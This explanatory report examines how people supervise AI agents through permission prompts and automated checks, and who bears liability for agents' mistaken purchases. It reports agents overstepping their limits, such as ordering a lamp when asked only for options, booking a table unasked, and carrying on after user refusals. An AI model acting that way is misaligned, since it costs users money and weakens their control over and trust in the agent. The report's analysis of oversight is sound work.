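Permission prompts could improve a user's trust in all these respects, because each one shows what the agent is about to do. But a user who approves 50 emails without reading them has no evidence about the agent's work except that nobody has complained yet.

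### When an agent should ask

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a rule for when software should act by itself, ask first or do nothing. The software estimates how likely the user is to want the action, then picks the option with the best expected result. Horvitz tested the rule in LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking.

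Horvitz scored the possible outcomes from 0 to 1, but the rule is easier to follow in money. Let q be the probability that the user wants the action. An unwanted action does harm H, a missed opportunity to help costs B, and a question costs the user k in time and attention. The expected costs are then:

- acting: (1 − q) × H
- asking: k
- doing nothing: q × B

Asking is better than doing nothing when q is above k/B, and acting is better than asking when q is above 1 − k/H. Suppose a question costs 10 cents' worth of attention (k) and a missed opportunity costs $2 (B). The agent should do nothing unless q is above 5%. If it could draft an appointment that takes 40 cents' worth of effort to delete (H), it should go ahead without asking once q is above 75%. If it could send an email that would do $50 of harm if unwanted, it should not send it without asking unless q is above 99.8%. An agent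 that is 95% sure the user wants the action should therefore draft the appointment but ask about the email.

These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is worse for someone concentrating on another task, and a failure to help is worse for someone in a hurry. LookOut gave users time to read an email before offering help. If they ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

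The money version assumes that the user's answer is right. That was reasonable for LookOut, which asked about an email the user had just read. It is less reasonable for an agent that asks dozens of times a day about steps the user hasn't followed. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the user notices, and L the loss if nobody stops it, a prompt prevents an expected loss of

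p × d × L

If an agent's action has a 1% chance of causing a $100 loss, a permission prompt is worth $1 to a user who always notices a harmful action. In a recent experiment, people caught a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. At that rate, the prompt is worth about 14 cents.

Someone who values their time at $30 an hour uses 25 cents' worth of it when they spend 30 seconds reading a permission prompt. This is worthwhile if it prevents an expected loss of $1. But if the agent makes a $100 mistake only once in 1,000 actions, even perfect attention prevents an expected loss of just 10 cents per prompt. If a user stops reading prompts like that, the problem is that the provider asks too often, not that the user overtrusts the agent.

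### What people do with the prompts

The 13.6% comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programmers. In August 2026 the company reported that users approved 97% of single permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed.

The 97% approval rate is little evidence by itself of whether users check requests, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, since people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but it does show that users are willing to say no to the agent. A plan describes a whole piece of work in terms the user cares about, while a single permission prompt may show one technical command out of hundreds.

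Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips checks.

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the automated check missed.

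The testers had little to lose from a bad command because they were not working on their own projects, so they may well have paid less attention than they normally would. Anthropic also designed the comparison while arguing for replacing prompts with the automated check.

Testers in the experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many permission requests start approving them without reading them. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start.

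If the trend is real, every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less useful. Suppose an agent asks about 50 trivial actions, each with a 1% chance of losing $1, and then about a payment with a 1% chance of losing $1,000. If the user notices 17% of errors throughout, the trivial prompts prevent an expected loss of about 9 cents in total, and the payment prompt prevents one of $1.70. But if the trivial prompts wear down the user's attention so that the user notices only 5% of errors by the time of the payment, the payment prompt prevents an expected loss of only 50 cents.

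Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

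Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these answers are accurate, programmers should catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own projects, though people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

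Reports of damage suggest that many users never see a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The study attributes 31 cases to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever code is inside it. Because the study covers only cases in which something went wrong, it can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

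Ordinary software has the same problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they install an app. People also tend to accept a consent box that looks like familiar boilerplate. With agents, judging an action may also require facts that the action itself doesn't show. Suppose an agent selling a bicycle asks its user to approve the message "Tuesday at six is fine." The message looks harmless, but if the agent has already sent the buyer the user's address, approving it invites a stranger to the house.

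### People who don't write software

Consumers might do better than the testers if prompts used plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its job, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

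Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven that went too far. That is far better than 13.6%, but they had an easier job. They saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and those seven made up more than a third of the actions, so participants had constant reminders to pay attention. A dangerous action from a good agent may come after weeks of harmless ones.

Not all of the other 40% were oversights, either. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. Some users probably wanted the call, and although they hadn't asked for it, their approval gave the agent permission to make it.

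Yan let another group decide in advance by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the job. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action.

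It isn't clear why they were more lenient. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already done the part that needed care. Yan also added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the groups may have differed. Asking people only about selected actions didn't solve the problem either. In a third group, an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them.

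People in all three groups felt about equally in control, although the groups blocked different amounts. A provider that asks its customers whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about whether its prompts protect them.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People also supervise agents differently as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people used Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.)

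A user who has stopped approving each step may trust the agent more, may be tired of clicking, or may have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic favors the last explanation, arguing that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is a sensible way to supervise, and the rise in interruptions is evidence that some experienced users still watch their agents. It doesn't show that they watch more closely than before, because interruptions should rise anyway when people turn approvals off. Users have little reason to interrupt an agent that already stops at every step. The figures are also averages, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who turned approvals off.

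Many interruptions have nothing to do with oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". That is fair in absolute terms, since they leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, but the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience.

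Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. At the time, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so new users began that way whatever they preferred. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who dislike an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times, so the experienced group probably contains more people who trusted it from the beginning.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger for single prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said they read nothing when they had three hours left to deliver. A deadline doesn't make an agent more reliable, so not reading because of one can't be a sign of calibrated trust.

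Growing trust can still explain some of the change, since 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. It could also explain part of the trend among Anthropic's testers, because 50 harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, so a tester who read it could have judged it without relying on the agent's record. The testers who approved it late in a session had more likely stopped reading.

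Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the most pessimistic view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that using an agent for a long time weakens the skills people need to oversee it. This is a version of what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. The paper cites experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

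The evidence best supports a mixture. Some programmers probably supervise better by watching and interrupting, because they can run the code, compare versions and undo changes. Anthropic itself warns that the shift to this kind of supervision may be slower or take a different form where work is harder to check. Users of consumer agents have less to gain from it because, for example, a message may arrive before they can interrupt the agent sending it.

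### What a prompt does besides preventing losses

Anthropic's results are a strong argument against asking permission for every action. The automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it wasn't subject to fatigue. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make this check the default in most of its Claude apps.

However, a user may not want an action even when it is safe. An automated check might correctly classify accepting a dinner invitation as safe, but it can't detect that the user has quarreled with the host since the last email. A prompt lets the user refuse for any reason. The formula p × d × L leaves this out unless L includes the user's wish to decide. Delegation regret suggests that people do care about deciding, even when the result is good.

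Averages also don't show that some users do read the requests they approve. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

But a user who approves everything without reading it has the final say only in theory, and may also feel safer than they are. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their authority to refuse more when an agent asks about something they have an opinion on. An agent might therefore give its user more control by asking three questions about what they want than by asking 100 about how to do it.

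Agents may not need to ask for permission as often as they do. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once in 125 actions. Nearly half of the actions in that sample were software engineering, though, and an agent that mostly sends messages and makes bookings would have to ask much more often.

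### How a manager supervises a person

Lee and See note that trust between people replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. A manager might read every letter a new assistant writes in the first week, then only the letters to important clients, and set a limit on what the assistant can spend without asking. Few managers would see these checks as a failure to trust the assistant, although some philosophers think monitoring conflicts with trust.

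Programmers supervise agents in similar ways. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% said they set limits in advance, 69.2% that they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52.3% that they check the result afterwards. But 40.2% also said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring.

A manager supervising a long project usually checks it at a few points along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents by extending Horvitz's rule from single decisions to tasks with many steps. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A user who checks only at the end may have to search all ten steps for the first mistake and redo everything after it, while checking every step wastes time on the ones that went well. The paper's model chooses when to check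 so that the whole task should take the least time.

They tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checks along the way reduced the time taken by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model assumes that people can recognize a mistake when they see it and fix it by redoing some steps. But redoing steps can't fix some mistakes, such as sending an email that offends its reader. People also miss mistakes. In the group's small preliminary study, eight people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they were looking for errors. In some of these trials, the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was hard to say whether that was a mistake.

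AI agents and human assistants differ in who decides what to ask. An assistant who asks a manager about everything looks incompetent and gets less done, so most assistants ask only when something seems unusual. The manager can therefore tell from the question itself that something may need attention. An agent loses nothing by asking, and many permission systems prompt the user for every action of a certain type, however routine. Users of these systems can't tell from the appearance of a prompt whether the action is unusual.

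A human assistant also tends to understand how far an answer extends. If a manager says not to contact a client, a sensible assistant won't ask a colleague to do it instead. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that a coding agent stopped asking for permission after several refusals but carried on with the work. The agent may have found an acceptable alternative, but the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

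If an assistant makes a serious mistake in 5% of letters, a manager who carefully reads 20 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one such mistake. A user who approves all of an agent's letters without reading them learns nothing about how reliable it is. Reading a random sample would help the user decide how much to trust the agent, at least until the provider changes the model.

Busy managers sometimes sign letters they haven't read. A good assistant who notices this will point out the important paragraph before the manager signs. But an AI agent may be unable to detect whether its user has read a permission prompt.

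## Who answers for an agent's actions

A user who approves one bad purchase among 50 harmless requests still has to pay for it. Someone let down by another person usually has some recourse. An employer can dismiss an assistant, a client can sue a careless accountant, and anyone can reproach a friend. This may recover part of the loss, and the prospect of it gives the other person a reason to take care. An AI agent has nothing to lose and can't pay compensation, so any recourse has to be against someone else.

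### Pay, monitoring and sanctions

The principal-agent problem is economists' name for the difficulty of getting someone else to act in one's interests. A principal asks an agent (in this literature, usually a person or a firm) to do something, but the agent knows more about the work and may want something different. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analyzes the case where the principal sees the result but not the effort behind it. For example, if a house sells for a low price, the owner can't easily tell whether the broker was lazy or the market was weak.

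The usual remedies are pay that depends on results, monitoring, and sanctions. Suppose a decorator could save $200 by using cheap paint from an expensive tin. The client has a 25% chance of noticing, and getting caught would cost the decorator $1,000 in refunds and lost work. Cheating then has an expected cost of $250, so it doesn't pay. In general, it doesn't pay when

q × S > g

where q is the chance of detection, S is the sanction and g is the gain from cheating.

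A user has no S to apply to an AI agent. Monitoring lets the user catch the agent's mistakes but doesn't deter them. The closest thing to pay is the reward used in training, a score that makes the rewarded behavior more likely. But the provider sets that reward long before the user gives the agent a task.

The user's principal-agent problem is therefore mostly with the provider. All three remedies can work on the provider, though one customer's threat to leave may not be enough. Suppose the provider earns a $10 commission whenever its agent picks a certain hotel, and a customer who discovers this will cancel a $240-a-year subscription. If the chance of discovery is 1%, steering the customer costs the provider an expected $2.40, which is less than the commission. A $2,000 fine for each proven case would raise the expected cost to $22.40, making the steering unprofitable.

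The chance of discovering an incident involving an agent may well be low. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a public record of 59 such incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to discover, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

### How the law treats a human agent

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), courts ask what authority the agent had. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that judges often follow, distinguishes two kinds. An agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has authority.

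Suppose a restaurant owner tells a new purchasing manager never to spend more than $1,000 on one order. The manager buys a $3,000 oven from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. The manager had no actual authority to buy it, but the owner gave them a job that normally includes such purchases, so the owner probably has to pay. The owner can then claim the loss from the manager, who had a duty to obey lawful instructions. The manager also had a duty of loyalty, which rules out taking a secret commission from the supplier.

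This protects the supplier, who couldn't have known about the limit, and leaves the loss with the person who ignored it. An AI agent can't be made to bear the loss in this way. The *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which makes an agent that overspends more like a faulty tool than a disobedient manager. The user has to pay the supplier and can claim only from the provider, if anyone. A court could perhaps treat the provider itself as the user's agent, with a duty of loyalty. The provider would presumably reply that it only supplies a tool and doesn't act on the user's behalf.

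### Rules that apply to purchases

According to Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, no US, EU or UK law in force specifies whether a purchase is unauthorized when an agent overspends or buys the wrong thing. Older, more general rules apply instead.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts. The term covers any program that acts without human review, including a 1990s ordering system. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also recognizes these contracts, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The 1999 act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's program, such as ordering 11 lamps instead of one when the program gives them no chance to correct the order. It doesn't obviously help when their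 own program makes the mistake.

A customer's liability for an agent's payment depends on the type of card. If a payment is unauthorized and the customer reports it in time, federal law typically limits the customer's loss to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But it is hard to show that an agent's payment was unauthorized. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, the law presumes that a customer who hands over credentials for payments has authorized the agent's payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the customer intended. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, apparent authority is enough for a payment to count as authorized. Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods they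 didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

Goodwin considers the division of liability between customers and banks largely settled, but Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. One possible argument for greater liability is that Regulation E refers to a "person" to whom the customer gave access, and software isn't a person. A bank could answer that the agent's provider is a person, since companies count as persons in law.

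Banks have tried to settle who is liable for an agent's actions. In October 2026, Bank of America was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents made, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). By November, major banks were telling customers that they would bear the loss if their agent made a mistake or was hacked, according to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026). Citi's new terms treat everything an outside company's agent does as the customer's own act, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

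A bank's agreement can't make customers bear more of the loss from unauthorized transfers than Regulation E allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. So the new terms probably change little when an agent buys the wrong thing, because the customer was likely to be liable anyway. They seem easier to challenge when a hacker takes over the agent, because the customer never authorized the hacker. California is examining whether the banks are shifting losses to customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

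Providers limit their liability too. The US terms of use that OpenAI introduced in December 2024, well before Dots, capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. The cap for someone who had paid $20 a month for a year would be $240. Meta's general terms from January 2025 used the same formula, so the cap for a free product would be $100. OpenClaw's open-source license disclaims liability altogether. Consumer law may override such terms in some cases.

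Vogel notes that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The statute, in force since January 2026, also applies to people who use AI. If an agent's message defames a neighbor, the user can't argue in defense that the AI did it by itself, though the statute leaves open who was at fault.

So far, courts have dealt more with agents' access to websites than with unwanted purchases. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, concerns whether a shop can exclude an agent sent by a customer.

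EU consumers can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although this doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates. If they dispute a payment, a record of the card's use doesn't necessarily prove that they consented. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so it might help someone whose agent deleted their family photos, but not someone whose agent bought a lamp they didn't want. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

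### A lamp that nobody approved

Suppose Dana, who lives in the United States, asks her agent to find three desk lamps and send her the options. Instead, it orders a lamp for $180 from a shop that has her credit card on file. The simplest remedy is to return the lamp, if the shop accepts returns. Otherwise, she has four possible claims.

| Claim | Ground | Evidence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
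| Against the shop | She never agreed to buy | Her instruction to the agent | Poor, because the order came through her account and the shop couldn't see the instruction |
| To the card issuer, for an unauthorized charge | The agent had no authority to buy | Her instruction, and what access she had given the agent | Poor if she connected the card or the shop account herself |
| To the card issuer, for goods she didn't accept | She refused the lamp | Proof that she refused it or sent it back, and a written dispute within 60 days of the statement | Better, but the shop usually bears the loss |
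| Against the provider | The agent went against her instruction | The conversation and the activity log | Good on the facts, but the terms may limit what she can recover |

The shop might contest the third claim by arguing that the agent was her designee, since Regulation Z refers to goods that the consumer "or the consumer's designee" didn't accept. If she had paid with a debit card, she would not have this claim under federal law, though the card network's rules might help. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases, so she might not need the claim if she had used one of its cards.

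An unwanted service is harder to refuse than a product such as a lamp, because there is nothing to send back. Vogel recounts that investor Jason Yeh asked an agent called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The agent booked a table, and Yeh was left with a $200 cancellation fee.

Dana's instruction was also unusually clear. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, while the provider could argue that it delivered exactly what the user asked for. When the instruction doesn't cover a point, Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

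Who ought to pay is a different question. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In Dana's case that is surely the provider, which could have blocked the checkout until she approved it, while the shop had no access to her conversation. But if providers refunded every disputed purchase, some customers would claim they had never approved purchases they merely regretted, and others would take less care over their instructions. Goodwin warns shops about this kind of buyer's remorse. A reasonable compromise would make the provider pay whenever its agent breaks a recorded instruction, but not when the customer simply dislikes the purchase.

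### What a payment record proves

That compromise needs good records. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules meant to close this gap. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on digitally signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket.

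A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed description of the basket, including the price.
2. If the user is present, they see the final basket on a screen that no language model controls, and sign the mandates.
3. If the user is absent, they have already signed limits, such as a maximum price. The agent signs the final mandates with its own digital key.
4. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary code, not a language model, to check the signatures and any limits. They then issue signed receipts.

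Each mandate contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the basket, so nobody can change the contents afterwards without the fingerprints failing to match.

If Dana's shop had required a mandate, the order should have failed, because she hadn't signed anything. But suppose she had signed a mandate on Monday allowing up to $200 on things for the house, then asked only for options on Tuesday. The lamp would fit the mandate's limits, so the records would show a valid purchase. The protocol recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

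The agent also drafts the mandate from its own understanding of what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how it does this. If the draft misstates what the user wants and they sign it without reading it, the signed mandate is strong evidence against them.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a similar dispute, in which an agent buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer has a record of the order, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but they don't connect the charge to the task. Aashis Luitel, who wrote the article, proposes a signed record of each task's limits that travels to the shop and the payment service, with a check before every action. A Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain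 agents to keep real-time records but wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

Even if a complete chain proved that the agent broke a limit and that the shop failed to check, somebody would still need a rule for dividing the $180 among the shop, the provider and Dana. AP2 doesn't cover dispute resolution. An earlier version had an illustrative liability table that distinguished wrong items the user had approved from those the user hadn't, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*. A draft proposal, IETF's *ADRP* (2026), would add signed rulings by arbitrators, but they would also need a rule for dividing the loss.

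### Whom people blame

The law cannot make an AI system pay, but people readily blame one. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. The story involved only those two parties, so some of the blame given to the AI may have been meant for the company behind it.

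Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame when the AI can't bear it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again.

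Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user, rather than to the company, in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to say how common the shift is, but even a small shift can matter. Suppose a juror moves two percentage points of fault from the AI to a victim who has lost $100,000. Under comparative negligence, the victim's compensation falls by $2,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still apply, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

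Nguyen and colleagues relate this to what Madeleine Elish called the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame when an automated system fails. A user who tapped "approve" on a technical request they didn't understand would be an obvious candidate for such blame.

People can also assign blame and payment differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot errors and apologies, users distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. So someone may blame the agent for a mistake but expect the provider to pay for it.

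In these studies, people mostly judged somebody else's accident. Dana is both the user and the victim, with $180 at stake, and would probably be less likely than a mock juror to blame the user.

### Refunds and trust

Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to shopping through AI agents in a September 2026 speech, according to Chargeflow. A promise to refund mistakes would probably persuade more people to try it, but they wouldn't necessarily trust the agent more. A full refund works partly by making the customer less vulnerable, so if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, the customer needs less of it.

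In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that binding contracts helped people cooperate, but participants tended to credit the contract rather than their partner, and trust fell when the contract was no longer available. A money-back guarantee may likewise lead customers to delegate more to an AI agent without trusting the agent itself any more. If the provider then ended the guarantee, customers might delegate less than if it had never offered one.

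A guarantee can still be good evidence about an agent. If an agent makes a $100 mistake in one errand out of 1,000, refunds cost its provider an average of 10 cents per errand. If it makes one in every 20 errands, they cost $5 per errand. The provider could easily afford to refund every mistake only at the lower rate, so the offer gives customers some reason to expect few mistakes. The American Express protection is weaker evidence because American Express doesn't build the agents its customers use.

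An experiment could test whether a refund guarantee makes people trust an agent more or only reduces what they stand to lose. It would offer the same agent with and without the guarantee, then ask people how often they expect it to make mistakes and how much they would let it buy. If the guarantee made people willing to let the agent buy more but didn't change how often they expected mistakes, it would have reduced their possible losses without changing their trust in the agent.

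## Design for customers who are not experts

Good design can prevent many mistakes that would otherwise need a refund, but most studies of agents have used participants who know a lot about computers. Pochampally and colleagues recruited computer science students who had all used ChatGPT, most of Oh and colleagues' participants were students, and Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts used professional testers. Yan's 113 participants from outside the software industry are the main exception, but they supervised an agent for only one simulated day.

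Experts may also be warier than ordinary customers. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. An agent needs that access to manage an inbox. Some may have been thinking of work email. But a design that relies on users' caution could work for these practitioners and fail for someone who doesn't know what to be cautious about.

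### What first-time users believe

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 adults use one or both of two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants were aged 18 to over 65. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a talk.

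Many users misunderstood what the agent was doing. When Operator asked them to "take over" so that they could sign in to a website, some thought they had to make the slides themselves. "You're throwing the job back at me," one complained. Some gave the agent only the first step of an errand, expecting to continue from there, but it treated that step as the whole job. Another user wondered whether hiding the progress reports would make the agent work faster.

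Fourteen of the 31 users ran into a technical failure, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer or themselves. People who blame themselves for an agent's failure have no reason to trust the agent less. Users also rated the agents fairly high for usability, with averages between 70 and 91 out of 100 depending on the agent and the errand.

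People are also unsure what an agent can see. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of agents that work in a web browser, had mostly vague ideas about what these agents collect, and one felt that an agent could "crawl all information" from the browser. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which people overestimated AI agents' abilities and tended to see different agents as one general intelligence, even when there was evidence against this. Someone with that belief would expect an agent that writes good letters to be good at buying insurance too.

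Most of the evidence about older people comes from technology simpler than today's agents. According to *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), people over 65 reported fewer worries than younger adults about consent and data security with voice assistants, possibly because they didn't fully understand the risks. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites research in which many older adults preferred agents that wait to be asked. If both findings hold for today's agents, an older customer may want a cautious agent but not know which permissions would make it cautious.

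### What consumers say they want

The best survey comes from *AI Consumer Research* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial services. In April 2026, a polling company questioned 5,026 adults with bank accounts, using quotas to match the population. Each person read about three increasingly autonomous versions of an AI tool for one area of personal finance. The table shows how many would "definitely" or "probably" use each version if it were available now.

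| What the AI does | Everyone | Aged 18–24 | Aged 75 and over | Financially vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and the customer acts | 36% | 49% | 17% | 46% |
| Acts, with permission each time | 30% | 40% | 14% | 35% |
| Acts alone within rules set in advance | 20% | 27% | 7% | 28% |

Everyone read the three versions in the same order, which may have exaggerated the decline by drawing attention to the AI's growing autonomy. The last column is worrying because financially vulnerable people were more willing than average to let AI act alone, even though a mistake would probably hurt them more.

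Many people also expect protection that doesn't exist. The FCA asked people what they could do if something went wrong after they took investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT. Only 40% knew they had no formal way to complain. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% chose at least one protection they didn't have.

Other surveys found much more support for agents that ask permission. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten of more than 1,000 people around the world preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes situations, even if asking makes them slower. The organization didn't explain in its published summary how it chose participants. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports that 77% of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan preferred to approve an agent's actions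 first. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, paid for that survey.

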